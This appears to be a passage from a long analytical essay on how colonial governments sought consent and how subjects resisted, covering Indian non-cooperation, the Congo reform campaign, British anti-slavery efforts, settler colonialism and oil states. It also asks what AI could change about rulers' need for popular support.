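Colonial governments usually had far better weapons than their subjects, yet they worked hard to win acceptance. In 1935 an official from Sierra Leone visited Nigeria and described how its government set up a local authority. Officers had to trace a people's history, find out which of its old institutions survived, and propose a chief or council that the people "will accept and obey now".

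Legitimacy is the belief, among subjects or outsiders, that a ruler has a right to rule. Bührer and colleagues note that European agents sought it from the people they ruled, from rival empires and from their own governments. Acceptance among subjects let them spend less on soldiers, and acceptance at home kept voters and members of parliament from interfering. A ruler could have either without the other. King Leopold, for example, was gaining a reputation in Europe as a philanthropist before most Europeans knew what his agents were doing in the Congo.

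### Borrowed authority and Guha's objection

Colonial governments in Africa borrowed the authority of chiefs. Karen Fields, quoted by Richens, called this the best available makeshift for "a state born illegitimate and forced to scrimp all its life". Ruling through chiefs also drew anger away from the governor, because people with a grievance often fought over who should be chief. In 1930, an official in the Gold Coast reported that any disturbances there were invariably "faction fights".

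People who obeyed a chief they respected did not necessarily think the British had a right to tax them. The Indian historian Ranajit Guha argued that most people in India never came to accept that right. In *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997), he used "hegemony", a term he took from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, to mean rule in which persuasion outweighs coercion. Guha held that the British state had hegemony at home, but that the state it built in India used persuasion less than coercion. He found it a paradox that the leading democracy of the West had set up an autocracy in the East.

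The British could rely on force in India even though they had very few soldiers there. Even the 80,000 European troops that the Peel commission wanted after the 1857 rebellion came to only about one for every 2,500 Indians. But villagers who remembered 1857 did not need to see soldiers to fear them. Indians also did much of the coercing. A landlord whose men beat his tenants, for example, helped keep order for the British without the use of their soldiers. INFLIBNET's *Dominance without hegemony*, a summary of Guha's book, explains that he applied the same description to India's own elite, which had not won over most of the people either.

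Guha's thesis is therefore hard to refute by counting troops. It is also hard to prove, because people who obey out of fear, habit or self-interest behave much like people who believe in their government, at least until someone calls for mass disobedience.

### Non-cooperation in India

In 1908 the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote to an Indian revolutionary that the British held India only because Indians helped them do it. Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer in South Africa, published the letter and made a similar argument in his 1909 book, *Hind Swaraj*. Their claim holds whatever Indians thought of the British, because even a clerk who hated the Raj helped keep it running by going to work.

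Gandhi later explained more exactly why a government wants consent. *Gandhi, Lawyers, and the Courts' Boycott during the Non-Cooperation Movement* (Jaffe, 2017) quotes a July 1920 article in which he wrote that every government masks its brute force behind its courts. He argued that it is "cheaper, simpler and more honourable" for a ruler if people submit of their own accord.

Gandhi had trusted British justice until 1919, when troops under General Reginald Dyer fired on a crowd in Amritsar and killed hundreds. Dyer also made the city's 93 lawyers serve as special constables, watch floggings and work as porters. Gandhi returned the medals he had earned for ambulance work in British wars, and on 1 August 1920 he launched the non-cooperation movement. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, endorsed it in September by 1,855 votes to 873, according to INFLIBNET's *Non-Cooperation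 Movement*. The party asked Indians to give up government titles and honorary offices, take their children out of government schools, and boycott the courts, the legislative councils and foreign goods. It also asked them to refuse service in Mesopotamia, where Britain was using Indian troops against the Iraqi revolt.

The boycott of foreign cloth probably did the most damage. Banglapedia's *Non-Cooperation Movement* reports that cloth imports fell from 1.02 billion rupees in 1920–21 to 570 million the following year. World trade also slumped in 1921, so the boycott may not explain the whole drop. The loss fell more on British mill owners and Indian importers than on the government, which lost only the customs duty. In January 1921, about 9,000 students left their schools and colleges for new nationalist ones. When the Prince of Wales landed in Bombay that November, he found empty streets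 and closed shops wherever he went.

Most lawyers kept working during the boycott of the courts, which Congress itself judged a failure. A few famous lawyers gave up lucrative practices, but India had 69,007 legal practitioners in 1921, and Jaffe finds only a very small number joined them. A lawyer who quit lost his income, and his clients hired someone else.

By December 1921 the government had arrested more than 30,000 people. It could rule without popular approval, but it reacted sharply to any threat to the army. In September it had arrested Mohammad Ali, a Muslim leader, for saying that Islam forbade Muslims to keep serving in British forces. Congress had also allowed its provincial committees to organise a refusal to pay taxes, and Gandhi was preparing to begin mass civil disobedience in one district, Bardoli. Then a crowd at Chauri Chaura in northern India killed more than twenty policemen.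 Gandhi, who insisted on non-violence, called off the whole movement on 12 February 1922.

The movement achieved none of its declared aims. Gandhi had promised self-rule within a year. He had also wanted redress for the killings in Punjab and, to win Muslim support, protection for the Ottoman sultan as leader of Islam. But the movement brought many new people into politics. Congress opened its membership to any adult who could pay a quarter of a rupee, tea workers went on strike in Assam, and women in Bengal picketed shops that sold foreign cloth.

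Indians kept supplying the taxes and soldiers the government needed most, so the movement only partly tested Tolstoy and Gandhi's claim. In its extreme form the claim was true almost by definition, since a government that nobody paid, served or obeyed was not governing. But it was hard to get millions of people to stop cooperating at the same time. Hardiman, in *Noncooperation in India*, finds that tensions among the leaders, and between them and the popular movements that had joined in, prevented a coherent national campaign. This fits Guha's view that the Indian elite had not won over the people it hoped to lead.

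### The campaign against the Congo Free State

Indians could at least stop buying British cloth. Congolese villagers had nothing to withhold that ordinary voters in Britain or Belgium would have missed, yet some of those voters took up their cause.

Edmund Morel, a clerk for a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships left Belgium for the Congo with guns, chains and explosives but no goods to trade, and came back full of rubber and ivory. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber, and he started a newspaper to say so. In May 1903 the House of Commons passed a motion on the Congo, and Roger Casement set out for the rubber districts soon afterwards. After Britain published Casement's report in February 1904, he and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association.

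*The Three Lives of the Casement Report*, by Plasman and Thewissen, describes what happened next in Belgium. Leopold dismissed the accusations as a British plot to take his colony. He encouraged a propaganda magazine written by his own officials, and introduced the 40-hour monthly limit on compulsory labour that his agents then ignored. Under pressure from Britain, he sent a Belgian, an Italian and a Swiss to investigate.

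Most Belgian newspapers took the king's side at first. They distrusted Liverpool's merchants, and a Liberal member of parliament complained that anyone who raised the subject was accused of treason. Only the socialists, through their paper *Le Peuple*, consistently supported Casement. But in November 1905 the king's own commission confirmed that his agents were committing atrocities. It also found that Casement had been wrong about his best-known case, and that the boy had lost his hand in a hunting accident.

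Few Belgians saw the commission's report, because the Congo government printed it in an official bulletin. Two Belgians, the Liberal Brussels professor Félicien Cattier and the Jesuit priest Arthur Vermeersch, then wrote popular books about it, so neither Liberals nor Catholics could easily dismiss the evidence as foreign or Protestant propaganda. Parliament reopened the question in February 1906. According to *Europe and Africa*, leading men of all parties studied the matter before Leopold approved a treaty of cession in November 1907. Belgium took over the colony on 15 November 1908.

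Historians disagree about how much the British campaign contributed. William Roger Louis thinks it did a great deal to end Leopold's rule, while Jules Marchal thought the king had little to fear from a Belgian public that hardly cared about the Congo. Pavlakis argues in *British Humanitarianism and the Congo Reform Movement* that pressure from Britain and the United States made room for reformers inside Belgium. This seems the most plausible account, because Belgian writers changed public opinion in Belgium but relied on an inquiry that Leopold is unlikely to have ordered without Casement's report.

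Self-interest also contributed to the annexation, since the rubber vines were running out and Belgium gained a colony. But parliament had been free to start annexation since 1901 and had not done so while rubber was plentiful. Pavlakis also concludes that the campaign made a material difference to people's lives in the Congo. The Congolese still had no say in who governed them, however, and Belgians soon forgot what had happened. When Casement exposed similar crimes by a rubber company in Peru in 1912, Belgian newspapers reported them in detail without mentioning that he had written about the Congo.

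### Britain's war on the slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s. It also spent decades trying to stop other countries from shipping Africans across the Atlantic. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and by the paper's estimate it cost 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The table gives the paper's breakdown.

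| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

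These items add up to 1.95 percent. The total of 1.78 percent is correct if it excludes the exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies to slave traders.

Most of the estimated cost was trade that Britain might have had if it had kept buying and selling people. The estimate is probably too high, because merchants and sailors who lost that business could earn at least something elsewhere. The direct spending was still large for the time. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a blog post about new research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, puts the £20 million that parliament paid to slave owners at about 5 percent of a year's national output. The former slaves received nothing. Around 1850, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was hunting slave ships.

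The patrols freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. Britain achieved more by threatening the countries that bought slaves. In June 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil agreed to enforce a ban.

### Was slavery already failing?

Historians disagree about how much Britain gave up by ending slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar islands were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Drescher (1977) replied in *Econocide* that British slavery was near the height of its potential in 1807, and that the public forced the government to act against the country's economic interests.

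The trade figures support Drescher. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising, but by 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15 percent, partly because its rivals were still importing slaves. Kaufmann and Pape describe Williams's thesis as discredited. *Capital and Coercion* (Martins 2026) finds that smaller slaveholders valued slaves as a store of wealth and as security for loans, as well as for their labor, which helps explain why they kept their slaves after the trade ended.

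Williams was right to look for self-interest behind abolition, but much of it was political. Blackburn points out in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that parliament expected the United States to ban slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. Conservatives who refused to reform parliament could also use abolition to show that they listened to the public. The costs fell mostly overseas, and the planters had only 20 to 36 reliable votes in the House of Commons.

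In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Three years later, almost a fifth of Britain's adult men had signed a petition. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the most committed abolitionists were Protestants outside the Church of England. They were sincerely concerned for enslaved people, but they also wanted to save England, because they believed God would punish the whole country for slavery. They linked the planters with the aristocrats and bishops who denied them equal rights at home. Many of them knew little about Africans and thought they were savages who needed to become Christians.

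After the Reform Act of 1832, these Protestants made up about 21 percent of voters and often decided which party governed. In 1833 abolitionists collected nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of eligible voters, and Parliament passed the law that ended slavery in the Caribbean colonies. Enslaved people had helped bring this about by rebelling in Jamaica in 1831. The planters' militias killed hundreds of them and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which outraged many British voters.

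The public's willingness to pay had limits. For years Britain taxed foreign sugar heavily, which raised the price of sugar but kept out much of the slave-grown supply. In 1846 Parliament decided to phase out the extra tax. Brazil and Cuba expanded their plantations, and by the late 1840s slave traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

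### Voters the exploiters did not control

The Congo and the slave trade are evidence that rulers sometimes help people who cannot hurt them. Most of the politicians involved wanted to win elections and avoid scandal. These incentives came from voters' beliefs, and Congolese villagers and enslaved Africans could not have created these incentives by withholding work.

In both cases, campaigners could publish what they knew in a country where the exploiters controlled neither the press nor most of the votes. Leopold subsidised several newspapers but could not close *Le Peuple*. About 68 percent of Belgians could read, and parliament had the legal right to take the colony from him. Slave owners in the United States were in a much stronger position because they had great wealth and dominated enough states to block any constitutional amendment against slavery. American abolitionists had a free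 press and plenty of supporters, but it took a civil war to free the slaves.

A free press and independent voters were not enough by themselves to end colonial rule or its abuses. Britain had both while it ruled India, and parliamentary criticism did not stop the bombing of Iraqi villages. Slavery was perhaps an easier target because it was plainly wrong by standards that most Britons already accepted, and because few people profited from it directly. Ending British rule in India would have meant giving up what many Britons regarded as their country's greatest possession.

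The campaigns were also slow. Cuba banned slave imports in 1867, sixty years after Britain banned its own slave trade. Leopold's rule in the Congo lasted 23 years, and many of its victims died before help came.

### What AI could change

Gandhi's remark about courts suggests a way to measure the value of consent to a ruler. Suppose 100 households each owe the government 10 rupees. Collecting from a willing household costs 1 rupee, and seizing the money from an unwilling one costs 8. The government keeps 900 rupees if everyone pays willingly and only 200 if everyone refuses. Consent is worth 700 rupees, so the government could sensibly spend several hundred on fair courts, ceremonies or schools to keep it. If seizing the money cost more than 10 rupees per household, a general refusal would bankrupt the government, which is roughly what Gandhi hoped for.

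Now suppose AI could find and take what each household owed at a cost of 2 rupees per household. The government would keep 800 rupees even if everyone refused to pay, so consent would be worth only 100 rupees. It would have much less reason to rely on a chief's authority or care whether people thought the courts were fair. Mass non-cooperation would also lose most of its effect if AI systems did the work of the clerks, police and soldiers whom Gandhi wanted to resign.

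A ruler would still need acceptance from anyone strong enough to replace him. If other people controlled some of the country's data centres or weapons, he would have to convince them that he had a right to govern, or at least that they were better off with him than with a rival. They would also have to agree on a successor. This kind of legitimacy might do little for people without such power. Rival parties in nineteenth-century Britain courted the abolitionists because votes decided who governed, but rivals who could decide that among themselves would not need public support.

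A ruler's own beliefs would still matter with AI, because he would have to decide what to use it for, and they would matter more if fewer people shared power. Lionel Charlton's objections did not stop the RAF from bombing Iraqi villages, but the same objections from Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's commander, might have. But a ruler's beliefs are not a dependable protection. Leopold treated the reports of atrocities as lies, and the officials around him had good reason to agree. A ruler who relied on AI systems for information would have the same problem if their developers had trained them to please him.

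Sympathetic outsiders might also lose their influence. British abolitionists succeeded because they could vote out a government, and many of them had gained the vote only after riots made the elite fear revolution. If AI meant that governments no longer needed their own citizens, people could still read about atrocities abroad and be horrified, but they would have much less power to make their government act.

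## Colonies that wanted land or minerals but not workers

The rubber companies in the Congo treated villagers terribly to get their labour. In other colonies, the colonists wanted the inhabitants' land or the metal under it, and could get workers elsewhere. These colonies come closest to what some writers fear from AI, because the inhabitants could do the colonists little harm by refusing to work.

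### Wolfe's thesis

In the best-known account of such colonies, *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) argues that settlers mainly wanted territory, which put them in conflict with anyone who already lived there. They therefore followed what he called a "logic of elimination". Settlers could remove a native society by killing people, expelling them, confining them to reserves, or assimilating them until nobody was left who could claim the land as a native. Because these methods varied so much, Wolfe distinguished elimination from genocide, although he thought one could turn into the other.

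He found an example in how Americans defined race. The child of an enslaved woman was a slave whoever the father was, and many states later counted anyone with a known African ancestor as black. But officials often required a minimum share of native ancestry to recognise someone as Indian, so mixed marriages reduced the number who qualified. Slave owners gained from having more slaves, whereas each additional Indian was another person with a claim to land.

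Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, quotes Wolfe's view that in a settler colony it is "not the colonist but the native who is superfluous". Because natives could not threaten to stop working, Wolfe thought they could pressure settlers only through ideas, for instance by disputing the settlers' right to the land. Davies disagrees, arguing that people whom nobody wants to employ may still be able to fight, trade or find allies. How well they fared often depended on which of these they could do.

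### Tasmania, California and South Africa

Britain settled Tasmania in 1803. Most estimates put the Aboriginal population at that time at 3,000 to 8,000. By 1830 the island had about 23,000 colonists, who grazed a million sheep on the best hunting grounds. Convicts did much of the work, so the colonists had little use for Aboriginal labour. In the war of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal fighters killed just over 200 colonists, and historians estimate that colonists killed 600 to 900 Aboriginal people.

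In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, but they caught only two. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, persuaded most of the survivors to move to an island in Bass Strait, and many of them seem to have believed they would be able to return. About 200 people went into exile, and only 47 were still alive in 1847. Disease may have killed more Aboriginal Tasmanians than the colonists did, but nobody kept count. Some Aboriginal families survived, mostly descended from women who had lived with seal hunters, and about 30,000 Tasmanians identified as Aboriginal in the 2021 census.

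The British government did not want this outcome. In 1830 the colonial minister, George Murray, warned that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the government's character. But it had no cheap way to restrain sheep farmers on the other side of the world, and it kept letting them have land.

In California, the newcomers wanted native workers at first. Prospectors found gold there in 1848, and that summer the military governor reported that more than half of some 4,000 miners were Native Americans, many of them working for ranchers. Then the gold rush brought in other workers. The non-native population rose from about 14,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852, and the new miners drove out most of the Native American miners.

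The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870, though the starting figure is uncertain because nobody had taken a census. He counts roughly 9,500 to 16,000 killings, many of them by state-paid militias. Disease, hunger and flight account for most of the remaining fall. Some Californians still wanted native labour, and an 1850 law let them bind native children to work. This demand for labour did not protect the children's families, since kidnappers sometimes killed the parents.

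White settlers in South Africa took land on a similar scale but needed far more workers. A 1913 law stopped Africans from buying land outside reserves covering about 7 percent of the country. By then the gold mines employed around 200,000 African men. The African population grew from about 4 million in 1911 to nearly 11 million in 1960. Africans lost their land and had almost no political rights, but the settlers were not trying to get rid of them.

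The demand for labour explains only part of this difference. Africans were also far more numerous than Tasmanians or Californians and had more resistance to European diseases. A better comparison may be with the San, who lived by hunting and gathering in the same region. In the eighteenth century, Dutch-speaking farmers on the Cape frontier organised raids in which they killed San men and took women and children to work on their farms. The farmers had more use for the Khoikhoi, who already knew how to herd cattle. They employed many Khoikhoi and, though they treated them harshly, had a reason to keep them alive.

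### Workers on the cattle stations

Wolfe built his theory on Australia, but settlers there sometimes depended on Aboriginal workers too. Few white people wanted to work on the northern cattle ranches, and for decades Aboriginal men and women did most of the work. Many received only food, clothing and tobacco. Davies argues that Wolfe's theory encourages historians to overlook the strikes these workers organised.

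In May 1946 about 800 Aboriginal workers walked off stations in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, and some stayed out for three years. In 1966 about 200 Gurindji people left Wave Hill, a station in the Northern Territory owned by a British meat company. They first asked for better wages and conditions but soon demanded their land. Trade unions and city voters supported them, and in 1975 the prime minister handed them a lease to about 3,200 square kilometres.

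By then many other Aboriginal stockmen had lost their jobs. In 1966 Australia's arbitration commission ruled that they should receive equal pay from the end of 1968. Station owners responded by hiring fewer of them, and helicopters and trucks were already making it easier to run a station with few workers. Families who had stayed on their ancestral land because the station needed workers often had to leave for towns and reserves. The Gurindji did better because they used their leverage to get land, which they could keep after station owners no longer needed their labour.

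Davies's main objection to Wolfe is about causes. He thinks that settlers wanted land and removed the inhabitants to get it, but that many of Wolfe's followers now treat elimination as the settlers' basic aim, as if they had a permanent will to destroy. If Davies is right, settlers should have left people alone where they did not want the land, and there is some evidence that they did so.

In the late 1830s the United States tried to move the native communities of Michigan west. Most refused, and only 651 of the 7,600 to 8,300 people left, according to Carlos, Feir and Redish in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*. They think resistance succeeded because Michigan's poor soil and cold climate made its land less attractive to settlers than Georgia's. The Cherokee in Georgia were successful farmers, and prospectors had found gold on their land. The army marched them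 to what is now Oklahoma in 1838, and about 4,000 died.

### Raid or trade

A settler who wants a tribe's land can buy it or take it. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, explain the choice by what each side would lose by fighting or by negotiating. Both sides have reason to negotiate when fighting would bring them heavy losses, but a side that can fight with few losses will more often take what it wants.

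*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) expresses this as an equation, S = CF − GF − CT, where S is the advantage of trading, CF is the cost of fighting, GF is what a group gains by fighting, and CT is the cost of trading. The group prefers to trade if S is positive. But the people who gain from a war often don't pay for it. In the example below, fighting would win the settlers land worth 100, and negotiating would cost them 20.

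| Situation | Cost of war to the settlers | Advantage of trade for the settlers | Advantage of trade for their whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 150 and the settlers pay for it | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| War costs 150 and other taxpayers pay nine-tenths | 15 | −105 | 30 |
| War costs only 15 and the settlers pay for it | 15 | −105 | −105 |

When other taxpayers cover most of the cost, the settlers want a war even though it makes their country poorer. Those taxpayers have a reason to object, even if they don't care about the tribe. If weapons become so cheap that the war costs only 15 in total, taxpayers lose that reason too.

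Anderson and McChesney think the United States moved from trading with Indians for land to taking it by force when a standing army replaced local militias. Settlers no longer had to do their own fighting, and the army created what they call "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare" (quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*). According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the government signed far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney estimate that the standing army added almost 12 battles a year, after allowing for population growth and newly settled land, according to the Mises Institute.

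The army is one possible explanation, but The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* notes that negotiation also became harder as settlers moved west. Eastern tribes were mostly farmers whose neighbours recognised their boundaries, while many Plains tribes followed the bison, so it was less clear who could sell a piece of land.

Treaties could also take land by force or the threat of it. The government removed the Cherokee under an 1835 treaty signed by a group that had no authority to speak for the nation. Anderson and McChesney count this period as mostly peaceful. Even when a treaty was validly signed, its terms depended on what would happen if the tribe refused. A tribe with a good chance of defending its land could hold out for a high price, but a weaker one had to accept less, perhaps without any fighting. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes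 that the government used its military superiority in this way to lower the prices it paid for Indian land.

The treaties became harsher over time. Carlos and colleagues cite political scientist Arthur Spirling's analysis of 595 land agreements from 1784 to 1911, in which words such as "peace" and "friendship" gradually gave way to words such as "relinquish". Carlos and colleagues also find that a tribe became more likely to give up land in a county once even a few settlers had moved into the next one. The tribes did not get a better price even though demand for their land was rising, because settlers and their government could increasingly ignore the tribes' rights.

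In California, more than 100 native nations signed 18 treaties in 1851. They gave up about 66.5 million acres and expected to keep 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties and hid them, so the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that some of the promised reserves contained minerals. Once it became profitable to dig there, he said, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

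Weller may have been making excuses, but settlers did much of the killing in the West without the army's help. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, collected records of violence involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. They find that deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. Small groups of settlers in places with almost no government were responsible for most of the conflict, and the deaths stopped when government institutions were established. There were also fewer deaths where a tribe had strong leadership and military strength.

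This counts against the claim that a strong state caused the violence. Part of the disagreement is probably about which violence to count, since a regiment's battle on the Plains and a group of miners attacking a village have different causes. The killings may also have stopped when governments arrived because settlers already had the land they wanted. But in both accounts, tribes were safer when attacking them was dangerous.

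Candela and Geloso describe a colony where the colonists would have had to pay for any war themselves. French settlers called Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq in what is now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick for more than a century with almost no violence. They paid virtually no tax and could expect little help from France. In Quebec, by contrast, the French crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to defend 3,215 colonists. The Acadians became richer than the French in Quebec, and the peace lasted until Britain deported most of them in 1755. Geography also helped keep the peace, because the Acadians farmed mainly on salt marshes they had drained themselves and so competed with the Mi'kmaq for land less than most settlers would have.

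Money from the home country could also restrain settlers, if the home country kept control of policy. Candela and Geloso point out that between 1776 and 1867 there was less fighting with native peoples in Canada than in the United States. Britain wanted to avoid unnecessary wars because it was paying for Canada's defence, and it needed native allies in case the Americans attacked. Relations became much worse after Canada began governing itself in 1867. These native peoples were protected partly because they were useful as soldiers, even though settlers had little need of them as workers. Native peoples were therefore rarely completely unneeded, and how much they were needed could change with a peace treaty in Europe.

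### Oil and democracy

Oil gives a government a large income from very few workers, so oil states are the main modern evidence for the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments living on AI revenue would neglect their people. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that such governments tax people lightly and spend generously, which gives people less reason to demand a say. These governments can also afford large security forces.

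In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil income makes countries less democratic. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so researchers who compare countries may attribute the effects of older differences to oil. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its oil income grew. In general it did not, and a few results suggested that countries became more democratic.

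In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that studying such a long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the oil fields. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a move to democracy less likely after this change but not before it. If they are right, the effect of AI revenue will depend heavily on who collects it. A government that hosts another country's data centres and earns little from them will still need to tax its citizens.

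Governments influence how much oil they pump, so newer research relies on geology instead. Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that discovering 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, pushes a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades. In 2019 Traviss Cassidy compared countries by how much of their territory lies on rock that can contain oil, and found that oil made countries richer but also more corrupt and less democratic. Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies such as Norway's.

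### The Gulf states

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about one resident in ten is a citizen. Citizens pay no income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and can usually expect a government job. Migrants do nearly all the work in construction, shops and homes. Under the sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay in the country depends on an employer. Until recent reforms, migrants in Qatar needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country, and many employers still illegally keep workers' passports.

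The rulers of these countries need the migrants' work far more than the citizens', yet they treat the citizens far better. Rulers can deport a migrant who complains and recruit another from Nepal or Bangladesh. Citizens are harder to replace as supporters, because a ruling family needs people to staff the ministries and command the army, and its rivals might recruit discontented citizens. After revolutions began elsewhere in the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and benefits. The citizens' leverage came from the trouble they could cause, as the simple strike calculation would also suggest.

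The political scientist Jill Crystal found in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on merchants for revenue and had to consult them. In 1938 the merchants set up an elected council, which the ruler soon dissolved. Once oil money arrived, he no longer needed their taxes, and the merchants largely gave up politics in return for a guaranteed share of the new wealth. The bargain was comfortable but left them dependent on the ruler's willingness to keep paying.

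A ruler who shares oil money among citizens can save money by reducing the number of citizens. Kuwait has long refused citizenship to around 100,000 stateless residents. In 2024 its emir suspended parliament, and since then the government has withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. The official reasons include fraud and dual nationality, so saving money may not be the main motive. Still, the people affected had no secure right to the benefits they received as citizens.

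The Gulf states' generosity to their citizens also depends on having a lot of oil per citizen. Nigeria produces more than half as much oil as Kuwait but has roughly 150 times as many citizens, so its government could not afford to treat them as Kuwait treats its own. AI might produce enough wealth for every country to be as generous as Kuwait. But most people would then be treated like either Kuwait's citizens or its migrants, and the amount of wealth would not determine which.

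### Two comparisons with AI

Carvalho compares his worst case for AI to the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, which he attributes to "cultural alienation and technological disruption". He fears that people competing with AI will invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to imitate, so they will become less capable as machines improve. He also suggests that an elite might see no reason for the masses to exist once machines could provide the same services with less energy.

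Carvalho cites Wolfe, but in Wolfe's account the decisive factor is land. Colonists attacked Tasmanian hunters because they were living on sheep pasture, not because they had become worse at hunting. If this is the better explanation, an elite that merely had no use for other people would tend to ignore them, and the danger would come from the elite wanting something they held, such as energy, which Carvalho mentions.

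Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, fear that AI systems in poorer countries will decide who gets loans, insurance and contracts using digital records, which many farmers and informal workers do not have. A street trader without records could not get a loan, and without a loan she would not produce the records she needs to get one later. This could happen long before a machine could do her job. In their worst case, AI removes the need for most people's labour, and poor countries matter mainly for their land and for natural resources that companies extract with hardly any local workers. They describe this as a change from exploitation to exclusion.

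Their worry about credit is plausible, although better records could fix much of it. Their claim that colonialism depended on people despite its brutality is less convincing, because it was true of the Congo but much less true of Tasmania. Exclusion is an old colonial practice, and its history suggests that their worst case could be more violent than they imply. Outsiders who want only a region's minerals may not leave its inhabitants alone. Being invisible can also protect people from a government that wants to take something from them, as it did for African households that the chief left off the tax list.

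In a 2016 article that Davies describes, Wolfe and David Lloyd argued that automation was creating a surplus population which, like native peoples, stood in the way of capitalist expansion. Davies objects that the settlers were the original surplus population. Industrial Britain had more poor people than it could employ, and it sent many of them to the colonies, where they earned some of the highest wages in the world. Today's urban poor have nowhere comparable to go and pay high rents for tiny spaces in slums.

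In Davies's example, the British poor and the Tasmanians were both surplus to somebody's economy in the 1820s, but he does not emphasise that the Tasmanians had land others wanted. The British poor owned nothing their rulers wanted to take, and they could be sent elsewhere at other people's expense. They were treated cruelly in workhouses and on convict ships, but nobody organised a line of 2,200 men to drive them out of England, as colonists did to drive the Tasmanians from their land.

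### What could play the part of land

If AI took over most work, its owners would still need electricity, building sites and minerals for machines. They could get most of this without taking anyone's home, since solar panels can stand in deserts and at sea. But Australia was also mostly empty by European standards, and colonists still fought over the river valleys because that land was the most valuable. Data centres likewise tend to need water, existing power lines and stable ground, which also attract people to an area.

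Competition could also work through prices, without violence. Imagine a field that can earn $1,000 a year from wheat or $20,000 from generating power for AI. A farmer who owns the field becomes rich, while one who rents it loses his living, and anyone who buys bread pays more if enough fields change use. Whether owning something valuable helps or hurts people depends on their ability to defend their right to it. Native Americans had treaties, and courts at first recognised some tribes as sovereign. But in 1831 the Supreme Court called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation", and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes. Citizens of a democracy have much better protection because they vote for the legislature and share its courts, but the argument about AI is that they might lose this influence.

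For most people in rich countries, the thing worth taking would be a claim on the public budget, such as a pension or a basic income. Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai as a milder precedent than indigenous peoples. Conscripts with rifles made these hereditary warriors obsolete, and their hereditary stipends took up around a third of government spending in the early 1870s. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds that were worth much less to most samurai, and the next year its conscript army defeated those who rebelled. Most samurai survived, and many found work as officials, teachers or policemen. People living on a basic income after full automation would not have those jobs to turn to.

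The samurai lost their stipends after they had lost their military importance, when they were in a poor position to bargain. Native communities in Michigan acted sooner, saving some of their annual payments for ceded land and using the money to buy plots at the government's public sales. This gave them the same kind of title as their white neighbours, which was harder for the government to ignore than a treaty. In 1850 about 6,000 Native people still lived in Michigan, on reservations or on land they had bought.

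## How colonial systems ended

Colonial governments needed their subjects to work, fight and obey, so subjects could bring them down through strikes, mutinies and revolts. Colonial rule could also end without any resistance from subjects, if a stronger state conquered the colony, the ruling group split, or voters in the home country decided to give the colony up. Resistance and wars elsewhere both raised the cost of ruling, so collapse due to cost depended only partly on the subjects.

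Japan's empire is the clearest case of a colonial system that its subjects did not bring down. American forces destroyed it from outside. Jansen and Osterhammel, in *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, find that no liberation movement in Japan's colonies or occupied territories was able to challenge its rule before 1945. Most other colonial systems ended through both internal and external causes, and it is often hard to say which mattered more.

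### The Haitian Revolution

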